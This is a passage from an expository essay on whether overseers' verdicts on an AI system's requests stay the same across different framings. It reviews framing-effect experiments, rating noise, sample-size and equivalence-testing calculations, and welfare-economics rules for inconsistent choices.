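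In a second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir showed each of 292 students both framings. About 50 minutes of other tasks separated the two versions of the disease problem, and about 25 minutes separated those of the candidate problem. The researchers also changed the names of the programmes and candidates so that repeated names would not reveal the link between versions. In the disease problem 72% of students made the same choice both times, and in the candidate problem 62% did.

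The students' first answers are less reassuring than that result, which suggests that most verdicts would survive the check. LeBoeuf and Shafir randomized the order of the framings, so they could also compare first answers alone, as if each student had seen only one framing. In the disease problem, 25% of those who first read about lives saved took the gamble, compared with 57% of those who first read about deaths. If the two groups were alike, this 32-point gap means that at least 32% of the students would have given a different first answer had they started with the other framing.

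Far fewer students visibly changed their minds. Of the 28% who switched, three quarters (21% of all students) switched in the direction the framings favoured. So, ignoring sampling error, at least 11% of the students gave the same answer twice even though it depended on which framing they saw first. They would have passed a consistency test only because they stuck with their first answer.

The students who enjoyed thinking were more consistent across framings. In the disease problem, 79% of those with high scores on the questionnaire were consistent, against 65% of those with low scores. But the first framing they saw swayed both groups equally. LeBoeuf and Shafir conclude that thoughtful people are more likely to notice a potential contradiction between their answers and avoid it.

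In *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, Lambdin and Shaffer (2009) made the same comparison with 89 students at Wichita State University. The table gives the gap between framings in both studies, first using only each person's first answer and then using both answers. LeBoeuf and Shafir's figures in the second column are calculated from the shares of students who switched in each direction.

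| Problem | Gap in first answers | Gap when people answer both |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, LeBoeuf and Shafir | 32 points | 14 points |
| Candidates, LeBoeuf and Shafir | 16 points | 5 points |
| Disease, Lambdin and Shaffer | 49 points | 28 points |
| Marble lotteries, Lambdin and Shaffer | 57 points | 63 points |

The marble lotteries gave different results from the other problems. People choose between two lotteries in which the colour of a marble decides the prize. In one framing, the better lottery pays at least as much as the other for every colour, and 96% of people pick it. The other framing merges some colours that pay the same amount. The odds and prizes are unchanged, but the worse lottery now seems to have two ways to win and one to lose, and the better one only one way to win and two to lose. Only 33% of the people who answered both versions picked the better lottery in this framing.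 Presumably few of them saw that the lotteries were the same, so they didn't realise they had an earlier answer to copy.

Lambdin and Shaffer also asked a separate group of 72 students to study both versions of each problem and guess what the researchers were looking for. Under lenient marking, 32% guessed correctly for the disease problem and 3% for the marble lotteries. Noticing a repeated question is easier than guessing a hypothesis, so these figures probably understate how many people recognise a repetition. They are still consistent with recognition varying a great deal from pair to pair.

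Researchers have traditionally put a delay or unrelated questions between the framings to keep people from noticing the link. In three experiments, Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (*The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, 2018) measured framing effects without disguising the link, and they found no convincing evidence that disguising it was worthwhile. They think this fits the view that people don't regard the two versions as the same question. If that is right, some people who knowingly give two different answers are not making a mistake by their own standards.

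In *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues gave 1,846 people both framings of six kinds of problem, either side by side or at least a day apart. People who saw the framings together were more consistent. This doesn't flatly contradict Aczel and colleagues, since an effect can shrink and still be easy to measure, and a day is a longer separation than most experiments use.

How people became consistent matters more for the check. In a separate study, Lawson and colleagues put both framings of a gamble on one page and varied which came first. When the gain framing came first, more people chose the sure option in both. They apparently chose based on the framing they read first and then gave a matching answer to the second. Forcing people to slow down did not make them more consistent than leaving them alone, but rushing them made them less consistent when the framings were side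 by side.

In the grid case, suppose an overseer reads the loss framing and approves the controller, then reads the gain framing and approves it again. The check would record a frame-invariant verdict. Another overseer with the same attitudes might read the gain framing first and reject the controller both times. Both overseers are consistent, but their verdicts differ because they read the framings in a different order, so one overseer's consistency can't show that the order had no effect.

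Overseers who repeat their first answer can hide a framing effect. With several overseers, designers can detect the effect by choosing at random which framing each one sees first, then checking for disagreement among the first verdicts before looking at any second ones. The second verdicts are still useful, because an overseer who changes an answer despite the pull towards repeating it is clearly unsure about something.

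### Ratings used to train AI systems

The students in these experiments chose between invented programmes and lotteries. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at judgements closer to AI oversight, using the dataset in which 100 people had scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar requests and treated three as equivalent. There were 281 cases where the same person had rated both requests in an equivalent pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

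The share of raters who scored the two requests in a pair more than 30 points apart varied widely between pairs. It was only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 22% for two requests about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for the two reactor requests described earlier. The Goldman Sachs questions were easy to judge, with an average score of about 6, which may be why raters scored them more consistently.

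The two software requests had average scores of 48 and 49, but more than a fifth of the raters changed their score by over 30 points between them, some up and some down. A comparison of two groups, each seeing one request, would have missed these changes. Some of them may be ordinary inconsistency that would have appeared even if people had rated the same text twice. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so their wording seems to have shifted scores in one direction.

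Three pairs are very few, and not all of them would pass the check's equivalence tests. Ghafouri and colleagues found candidates with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure their similarity, and then read the candidates to judge which were equivalent. But the two Goldman Sachs questions are equally harmless rather than equivalent, since one asks which degrees senior executives commonly hold and the other asks where the chief executive went to college. One of the software requests specifies that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps, so a rater could reasonably score the second higher. The 16.7% may therefore include some sound judgements.

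In a follow-up survey, Ghafouri and colleagues used two pairs that differed only in surface wording. Two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed at least one score by 15 points or more.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Some of this link may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. An AI system that learns from the majority would therefore judge some requests differently depending on which raters stayed in the dataset. The researchers leave open whether it would judge them better.

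If overseers resemble these raters, dropping those whose verdicts change with the framing would probably make the remaining panel stricter as well as more consistent. It would also be hard to choose consistent overseers in advance, because the raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of their inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types by what underlies them. They illustrate the types with a second dataset, in which people rated replies from AI systems. They found 44 cases in which one person rated an identical reply to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart.

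| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view and answers because the task demands it | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task or isn't paying attention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 1 and 47 | 4 |
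| Genuine preference | The person holds a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

These proportions do not show how common each type is among ratings in general, because the list contained only inconsistent cases. Genuine preferences should mostly be stable, so few of them would appear here. The classification also depends on the researchers' reading of each case. They attributed the "Hello" ratings to non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain them, but a misclick might explain them too.

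The distinction is still useful for overseers. Someone who approves a routine file change may have no attitude to it at all, in which case asking again won't uncover a preference. An overseer who is undecided about the grid controller may be weighing real considerations that conflict, and might benefit from a fuller discussion. In the 44 cases, the scores changed even though the text was identical each time, so a change in score doesn't by itself show a framing effect.

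### Whether expertise helps

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other people. Philosophers ought to be less susceptible, since they spend their careers examining arguments and many of them know the standard framing problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for a level of expertise that would eliminate the effect.

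For their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person answered the disease problem in one framing and a similar problem about a nuclear accident in the other. On the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers took the gamble when the text mentioned deaths and 32% did when it mentioned lives saved. Among the others, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, though not significantly so.

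Half of the participants were told to reflect, to consider different ways of describing the case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took much longer to answer, but the framing effect was no smaller. Philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects, or who claimed expertise in the subject, were no less affected by the framing than the rest.

People's choices also moved closer to an even split when a problem came second, after a similar one with the opposite framing. This counts somewhat against Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". That misreading should have had the same influence whether the problem came first or second, since the sentence was the same.

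Order also affected judgements of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle about sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway vehicle. In one version, somebody flips a switch that diverts the vehicle towards the one person, and in another, somebody pushes a person into its path. The two actions were rated as morally equal by 24% of participants when the switch case came first and by 45% when the push came first. An overseer's verdict on the grid controller might also depend on which request came just before it, and rewording the grid request would not reveal this effect.

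Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) report slightly better results for philosophers in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They tested five kinds of framing in moral scenarios. Overall, the framings influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller among the philosophers, but the difference was not significant. Taken individually, only the disease-style problem clearly swayed the philosophers. In another scenario, a man could divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople's views depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, but the philosophers' views showed no clear effect. In a comment under the article, Wiegmann conceded that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several effects at once.

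### How far this applies to trained overseers

None of these experiments involved trained overseers ruling on real requests from an AI system. The nearest evidence comes from other professions, and it gives little reason to expect that overseers would be immune to framing. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite studies in which experts were as susceptible as novices, and others in which paying people did not reduce the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than students. Gaines repeats an anecdote from Kahneman, who wrote that Tversky had found the usual framing effect among public-health officials, and that the officials fell into an embarrassed silence when they learned how inconsistent their answers had been as a group.

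However, these professionals were mostly answering hypothetical questions. A real overseer of the grid would know things that the disease problem leaves out, such as how long the clinics' batteries last and how the manual procedure performed in the last shortage. The overseer could then rely on that knowledge and not just the wording. Kühberger mentions recent research in which describing a product positively or negatively had less effect, or none, once people had tried it. Running the manual procedure in a drill might therefore protect an overseer better than a lecture on framing effects, although none of these studies tested that.

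Unlike philosophers thinking about trolleys, overseers may also get feedback. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback is a more promising remedy than reflection. Such training would work best for frequent requests with quick, visible results. Approving the grid controller is a poor candidate, because a severe shortage might not happen for years, and overseers would learn little about a one-third chance from a single outcome.

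A heavy workload could make overseers' verdicts change more with the framing. The participants in these experiments had a handful of problems and usually no deadline, whereas an overseer might have dozens of requests waiting. Lawson and colleagues found that haste made people less consistent when they saw both framings together, which is how a busy overseer would probably see them.

The size of the shift will also depend on the request. Few raters changed their minds about the Goldman Sachs questions. The laboratory evidence is strongest for difficult trade-offs between a certain partial loss and a gamble, such as the grid request. Before relying on the check for such requests, its designers could give their own overseers practice requests, with the first framing chosen at random, and measure how much the first verdicts differ between framings.

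## Telling a framing effect from ordinary noise

An overseer might approve the grid controller on Monday and reject it on Thursday after reading the same text, just as the raters gave identical chatbot replies different scores. The overseer may have misread a number, misclicked or changed their mind. If designers count every changed verdict as a framing effect, they will count this noise too.

### How often noise breaks agreement

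Suppose an overseer has a usual answer to a request, and each verdict independently departs from it 10% of the time, whatever the framing. With four framings, all the verdicts agree only if none of them departs from the usual answer or all of them do:

0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 0.6561 + 0.0001 ≈ 66%

In the other 34% of cases the check raises a false alarm, because the verdicts differ although the framing had no effect.

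An error rate of 10% is realistic. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) had 260 students choose between gambles and gave them each problem twice in the same short block. Birnbaum set aside 40 especially inconsistent students, and the other 220 repeated their choice 84% of the time. If each answer is an error with probability e, two answers to one problem differ when exactly one is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.16 gives an error rate of about 9%.

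Judgements of AI output can be noisier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Under Birnbaum's formula, that implies an error rate of 20%, and an overseer with that error rate would give four matching verdicts only 41% of the time. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and some people may have changed their minds rather than made errors.

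Noise is worst in close calls. In the same study, people stuck with 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. Experts show a similar pattern. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions that two prints did or didn't match, and mostly changed the rest to "inconclusive". But they were very consistent on some pairs of prints and very inconsistent on others.

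An average error rate can therefore be misleading. If half of all requests have no noise and the other half have a 20% noise rate, the average is 10%, but every false alarm falls on the harder half, where the check would raise one 59% of the time. Designers probably want the check most for those harder requests.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, distinguish errors, such as misreading a problem, from real changes in preference, which tend to last for a while. They report that people reverse their choices less often between blocks of trials that are close together in time. An overseer may therefore agree with themselves more than 66% of the time when reading four framings within an hour, and less often when reading them over several weeks.

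### Repeating one framing unchanged

Designers can measure the noise by showing overseers the same framing twice. Let r be the share of overseers whose verdict changes between two showings of the gain framing, and d the share whose verdict changes between the gain framing and the loss framing. If d is no bigger than r, the changes between framings are not evidence of a framing effect.

If d is bigger, the excess gives an estimate of s, the share of overseers whose usual answer depends on the framing. Assuming that everyone is equally noisy, these overseers give different verdicts unless an error hides the difference, and the rest give different verdicts only by error:

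d = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)r, so s = (d − r) / (1 − 2r)

If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of error, then r, the share of overseers who would change their verdict between two framings through error alone, is 18%. If 31% change their verdict between the gain and loss framings, then s, the share whose underlying judgment depends on the framing, is about 20%.

This works better for a group than for an individual. Of the 31% who changed their verdict, only about half usually answer differently depending on the framing, and the others made an error. If someone who changed their verdict rereads the gain framing and gives the same verdict on it as before, the probability that the framing matters to that person rises from about 53% to 67%. That may justify a conversation with the overseer, but it isn't enough to conclude that framing affects their verdicts.

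A baseline can change a study's conclusion. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often three small language models changed their decisions in legal, medical and moral cases when the description changed but the facts did not. They compared this rate with the rate after a plain paraphrase. The table averages the results over the three models.

| Change in the description | Decisions that changed | Changed after a plain paraphrase |
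|---|---|---|
| Stressing particular values | 41% | 20% |
| Stressing short-term or long-term consequences | 30% | 20% |
| More vivid wording | 13% | 15% |

Without the last column, vivid wording would seem to change about one decision in eight, but the full comparison shows no sign that vividness had any effect beyond that of a paraphrase. These results come from language models rather than overseers, but the same comparison works for people.

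The repeat has to match the real comparison in everything except the framing. If an hour separates the gain framing from the loss framing, an hour should separate the two showings of the gain framing, because a repeat three days later would include changes of mind that the real comparison leaves out. The layout should stay the same too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated the same pair again with the order reversed. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, and that change may be partly an order effect.

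People may recognise a repeated request and copy their earlier verdict, which would make the noise look smaller than it is. Birnbaum and Wan recommend scattering the repeats among many similar problems in random order. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating only a small subset of items could be enough to show how reliable a set of ratings is.

### One overseer or separate groups

A test requires fewer overseers when each one sees every framing, because each person serves as their own comparison. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed a survey that asked 453 people about government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". The standard error of the wording effect, which measures its statistical uncertainty, was 0.070 using first answers alone and 0.033 using both answers. Matching that precision with first answers alone would have required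 about four and a half times as many people.

The drawback is that overseers tend to repeat their first verdict. Suppose 30% of overseers approve the grid controller when they read the gain framing first, and 60% approve it when they read the loss framing first. Everyone then reads the other framing and repeats their first verdict. Second-round approval is therefore 60% under the gain framing and 30% under the loss framing. Averaged over both rounds, approval is 45% under each framing, so the 30-point framing effect disappears from the average.

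Liu and Zhang show that combining the rounds gives the right answer only if the average influence of the first showing is the same in both orders. That condition fails here because copying lowers approval in one order and raises it in the other. Researchers often test for such a difference and combine the rounds if they don't find one. Liu and Zhang advise against this because, under mild conditions, the test is less likely to detect a difference than first answers alone are to detect the effect itself.

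In practice the distortion may be small. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* found little or none across six studies. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments on 13,163 American adults and found that asking the same people twice slightly but consistently weakened the measured effects. They still recommend asking twice for most surveys because it increases precision. Overseers could be more inclined than survey respondents to repeat their earlier answers, since they are accountable for their decisions.

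Showing each framing to a separate group prevents people from copying their earlier verdicts, but noise then makes framing effects look smaller instead of creating false ones. An error rate of 10% pulls both approval rates towards 50%, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 32. Separate groups also require many more people.

### How many overseers a comparison needs

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions, here the approval rates p₁ and p₂. The number of people needed in each group is

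n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. At 5%, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. At 80%, z₂ is 0.84. The first factor is then about 7.85.

LeBoeuf and Shafir found a gap of 28% against 68% in the disease problem. Detecting a gap that large requires about 21 overseers per framing (n = 7.85 × (0.2016 + 0.2176) / 0.16), and smaller gaps require far more.

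| Approval rates to tell apart | Gap | Overseers per framing |
|---|---|---|
| 28% and 68% | 40 points | 21 |
| 41% and 63% | 22 points | 78 |
| 55% and 65% | 10 points | 373 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1,562 |

The second row uses the average rates from the meta-analysis of disease-style problems that Kühberger describes. Detecting even an ordinary framing effect on one request therefore takes about 156 overseers. With only ten, suppose that four out of five approve under the loss framing and one out of five under the gain framing. Even if the framing made no difference, randomly splitting the same ten verdicts into two groups of five would produce a gap of at least 60 points about 21% of the time. A small panel can detect only very large effects on a single decision.

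The usual 5% significance level and 80% power may not suit oversight. Naqvi and colleagues explain that this pairing treats a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect. If missing an effect could get an AI system permission for something dangerous, designers might prefer 90% power, which raises the requirement in the 10-point row from 373 to 500.

### Pooling decisions of one kind

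An AI system that manages a grid might make hundreds of similar requests a year. Suppose eight overseers judge each one, and designers randomly assign four to the gain framing and four to the loss framing. A single request yields too few verdicts to detect a 10-point effect, but 94 requests yield 376 verdicts per framing, which is roughly enough.

A few people can supply a lot of data. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, Wyszynski and Diederich (2022) analysed 16,432 choices by 43 students, who faced problems that varied in the disease, the probabilities and the number of people. The students took the gamble in 60.1% of the problems framed as losses and 39.9% of those framed as gains. They had only one or three seconds to answer, so the gap may not be the same size for careful overseers.

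Verdicts from the same person are not independent, and some overseers approve far more than others. If each overseer saw only one framing, a few lenient people in one group could look like a framing effect. When whole clusters are assigned together, Naqvi and colleagues multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 verdicts per overseer and a ρ of 0.05, the required sample nearly doubles.

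Designers can avoid most of this penalty by randomizing the framing separately for each overseer and request, so that lenient overseers give verdicts under both framings. Wyszynski and Diederich also used a statistical model that gives each person their own baseline. But overseers may differ in how strongly framing affects them, so even a thousand verdicts from eight people provide little evidence of how it would affect a ninth.

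Pooling verdicts can show that the loss framing raises approval of grid requests by 10 points on average, but not which approvals the framing caused. It can also miss effects that point in opposite directions. If the loss framing raises approval of new controllers but lowers approval of maintenance shutdowns, the average effect could be zero. Designers should therefore decide which requests count as the same kind before they see the verdicts.

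### Several comparisons at once

Four framings make six pairs. When framing has no effect, a team that tests each pair at the 5% level would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. The actual chance is somewhat lower because the pairs share framings. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the team tests each pair at 0.83%. Detecting a difference between 55% and 65% then takes 576 overseers per framing instead of 373. A team that cares mainly about one comparison, such as gain against loss, can name it in advance and test it at the full 5%.

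Requiring one overseer to give the same verdict every time runs into the same problem. Unless the check allows for noise, adding framings makes it more likely to flag an overseer who is unaffected by framing. At an error rate of 10%, going from four framings to eight raises the chance of such a false alarm from 34% to 57%.

### Showing that the framing makes no difference

A test that finds no significant difference between framings does not show that verdicts are frame-invariant. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. A study can miss a difference because it is small, so a team that wanted its framings to pass could recruit fewer overseers.

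Equivalence testing requires the team to show that the framing doesn't matter. The team first states a margin, which is the largest gap it is willing to ignore. It then runs two one-sided tests, one in each direction, of the hypothesis that the true gap exceeds the margin. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it concludes that the gap is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. The table gives invented results for a margin of 10 points.

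| Overseers per framing | Approval rates | 90% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% and 45% | −13 to 23 points | Inconclusive |
| 800 | 50% and 48% | −2 to 6 points | Equivalent |
| 800 | 52% and 47% | 1 to 9 points | A real difference, but within the margin |
| 800 | 60% and 45% | 11 to 19 points | A difference beyond the margin |

An ordinary significance test would find no difference in either of the top two rows, but only the larger study rules out a gap of more than 10 points.

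Ruling out a gap takes at least as many people as finding one. If approval is near 50% and the framing truly has no effect, a team needs about 429 overseers per framing for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 10 points. Showing that it is under 5 points takes about four times as many. Most panels will have to pool requests of the same kind to reach these numbers, and the result then applies to that kind of request on average.

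*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases the margin on the smallest effect worth caring about. For an overseer panel, one guide is whether the gap could change the outcome. If a majority decides and about 80% of overseers usually approve, a 10-point shift will rarely matter in a large panel, but when opinion is evenly divided, even 3 points could change the result. The team should fix and justify the margin before collecting verdicts, and the presenter shouldn't choose it, because almost any framing will pass if the margin is wide enough.

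Two framings can get the same approval rate even when individual overseers switch verdicts in opposite directions, as happened with the two software requests. Repeating a framing shows how often verdicts change through ordinary noise. If approval is 50% under both framings, but 31% of overseers change their verdict between framings and only 18% change it when the text stays the same, the framing is affecting individual verdicts.

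## What agreement and disagreement across framings show

After allowing for noise, designers still have to decide what the remaining verdicts mean. An overseer who rejects the grid controller under both framings could be wrong both times, and switching verdicts may not be a mistake. Economists face a version of this problem because they usually judge a policy by what people would choose, which gives no clear answer when those choices depend on the wording or the default.

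### Counting only choices that no framing reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed relying on the choices that hold up everywhere and drawing no conclusion from the rest. They describe a choice situation by the set X of available options and an ancillary condition d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what people do but that an outside judge considers irrelevant to which option is better. The wording of a request, its order and its default would all count. Let C(X, d) be whatever the person is willing to choose from X under condition d. The person unambiguously chooses x over y if

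y is not in C(X, d), for every situation (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

In other words, the person never picks y when x is available. In the grid case, each framing is a different d. If an overseer rejects the controller under every framing, the manual procedure ranks above the controller for that overseer. If the overseer approves the controller under at least one framing and rejects it under another, neither option ranks above the other.

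Bernheim and Rangel prove that this rule never overrules a choice, meaning that if someone picks an option under any framing that counts, no other available option will rank above it. They also prove that any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options. The rule uses only people's choices, so it needs no theory of why they make them.

The rule's drawback is that it gives no ranking when the choice depends on the framing, which is where an overseer's judgement is most in doubt. Adding framings makes this worse, because a new framing can remove a ranking by reversing a choice but can never create one. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if analysts counted every conceivable choice situation, inconsistencies might make choices almost useless as a guide. Likewise, agreement across twenty framings is more impressive than agreement across two, but designers of a framing set will see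 it less often.

Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how often the rule leaves more than one option in ordinary data. They used 102 students' choices among payment plans and ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 single-person households. About half of the students and all of the households had made choices that contradicted one another. Even for them, the rule narrowed each set to about 1.3 options on average. That is encouraging, but nobody had designed those situations to pull choices in opposite directions, as the gain and loss framings do. An overseer also usually has only two options, so after one reversal the rule cannot rank them.

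### When each overseer sees one framing

To apply this rule, designers have to know what the same person would choose under each framing. They don't know this if each overseer sees only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out what a group's choices can still show under four assumptions:

- The framing doesn't change which option a person really prefers.
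- Who sees which framing is random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both framings prefers that option.
- A framing pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

In their hypothetical example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. 65% consent when they have to opt out, and 40% consent when they have to opt in. Under the last assumption, a default can only push people towards itself, so anyone who chooses against one default would make the same choice under the other. The 40% who opt in would therefore consent either way, and the 35% who opt out would refuse either way. The other 25% follow the default.

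| | Would refuse if they had to opt in | Would consent if they had to opt in |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse if consent were the default | 35% | 0% |
| Would consent if consent were the default | 25% | 40% |

So 75% of customers are consistent, and 40/75 of them, or about 53%, prefer to consent. In general, if p is the approval rate under the less favourable framing and q is the rate under the more favourable one, the consistent share is p + 1 − q, and the share of consistent people who prefer to approve is p / (p + 1 − q).

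If overseers of the grid respond as the students did to the disease problem, 28% will approve the controller under the gain framing and 78% under the loss framing. The method then implies that 28% would approve it under both framings, 22% would reject it under both, and the other 50% would approve it only under the loss framing. Among the half who answer consistently, 56% prefer the controller.

These percentages describe only the consistent people. In the privacy example, the share of all customers who prefer to consent could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, depending on what the inconsistent 25% want. Goldin and Reck warn that inconsistent people will often have different preferences from consistent ones. In data on an employer's pension plan, they found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling. Designers who ignore the overseers whose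 verdicts change may likewise be ignoring people with different priorities.

Averaging the two framings doesn't solve this, because it pulls the result towards 50%. Suppose 90% of overseers approve a request under one framing and 60% under the other. The average is 75%, but among the 70% who give the same verdict under both framings, 86% approve. If permission requires an 80% majority, the request fails using the average but passes if only the consistent overseers are counted.

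### A majority that no framing reveals

The assumption that a framing pushes everyone the same way may not hold. A quarter of the students who switched in LeBoeuf and Shafir's disease problem did so in the unexpected direction, though some may have switched by mistake. In the privacy example, the assumption would fail if some customers disliked being steered and consented only when consent was not the default.

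Goldin and Reck show that without this assumption, most people can prefer one option even though most choose the other under every observed framing. In a hypothetical population of 100 overseers, the consistent ones choose what they prefer, as before, but the framings push the others in opposite directions.

| Number of overseers | Gain framing | Loss framing | Option they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
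| 40 | Reject | Reject | Manual procedure |
| 20 | Approve | Approve | Controller |
| 20 | Reject | Approve | Controller |
| 20 | Approve | Reject | Controller |

Of the 100 overseers, 60 prefer the controller, but each framing leads a different 20 of them to reject it. Both the gain framing and the loss framing therefore produce 40 approvals and 60 rejections. A team that compared only the approval rates would find no framing effect and would wrongly conclude that most overseers oppose the controller.

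This population is extreme because everyone whose verdict changes prefers the controller. The result would be impossible if the framing pushed everyone the same way, because the share who prefer the controller would then have to lie between the two approval rates.

The preferences of the consistent group also become harder to measure. The formula gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60), or 40%, as the share of consistent overseers who prefer the controller, but the true share is 20 out of 60, or 33%. When each person gives only one answer, people who go against the expected direction look consistent, and the formula counts half of them on each side, which moves the estimate towards 50%. In the privacy example, 53% is therefore only a lower limit on the share of consistent customers who prefer to consent, and the true figure could be as high as 100%.

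Showing each overseer both framings would identify the 40 whose verdicts change, but not which option they prefer.

### The same mistake under every framing

Goldin and Reck's third assumption, that consistent people choose what they prefer, matters most for the check. The assumption fails when people make the same mistake under every framing.

Their example combines two influences on a choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Some people take whichever payment is the default. Others think about the choice but give too much weight to having money immediately. An impatient person may take the smaller payment under both defaults and so look consistent, even if they would prefer, on a longer view, to wait. Varying the default cannot expose this mistake, because the default didn't cause it. Researchers would also have to vary the timing, for instance by asking people to choose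 well before either payment was due.

A grid overseer could be consistent for a similarly poor reason. An overseer who is tired of being woken at night to run the manual procedure might approve the controller under both the gain and the loss framing. An overseer could also reach the same wrong verdict each time because the presenter left the relevant facts out of every framing.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much agreement across framings should raise confidence in a verdict. Call a verdict sound if it follows from the facts and the overseer's own values. Suppose that out of 100 first verdicts, 80 are sound, 10 are unsound because of the framing, and 10 are unsound because of a mistake that no change of framing corrects. Suppose also that a second framing produces the same verdict 95% of the time when the first was sound or based on such a mistake, but only 20% of the time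 when the framing caused the first verdict.

| Source of the first verdict | Number | Same verdict under a second framing |
|---|---|---|
| Sound judgement | 80 | 76 |
| The framing | 10 | 2 |
| A shared mistake | 10 | 9.5 |

Of the 87.5 verdicts that stay the same, 76 are sound, so agreement raises confidence from 80% to about 87%. Even if the second framing caught every verdict that the first had caused, the figure would be only 89%, because the shared mistakes would remain. If shared mistakes are common, designers will gain more by looking for them than by writing more framings.

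Disagreement is also limited as evidence that the first verdict was bad. With the same numbers, almost a third of the first verdicts that the check flagged would have been sound (4 of the 12.5 that change).

### Whether there is a true verdict underneath

When an overseer's verdict changes with the framing, designers might also conclude that the overseer has a true preference, which one framing revealed and the other distorted. They might then try to work out that preference and use it in place of what the overseer said.

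*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes economists who do something similar. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the parts of the model that represent loss aversion and distorted probabilities, and treats what is left as the patient's real preferences.

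Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control but the same feelings as Joe, an ordinary man. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning.

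Infante and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to more than double its value, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. They contrast this with energy customers who pay more than they need to for an identical supply. Those customers have plainly made a mistake, because the bills show which tariff is cheaper.

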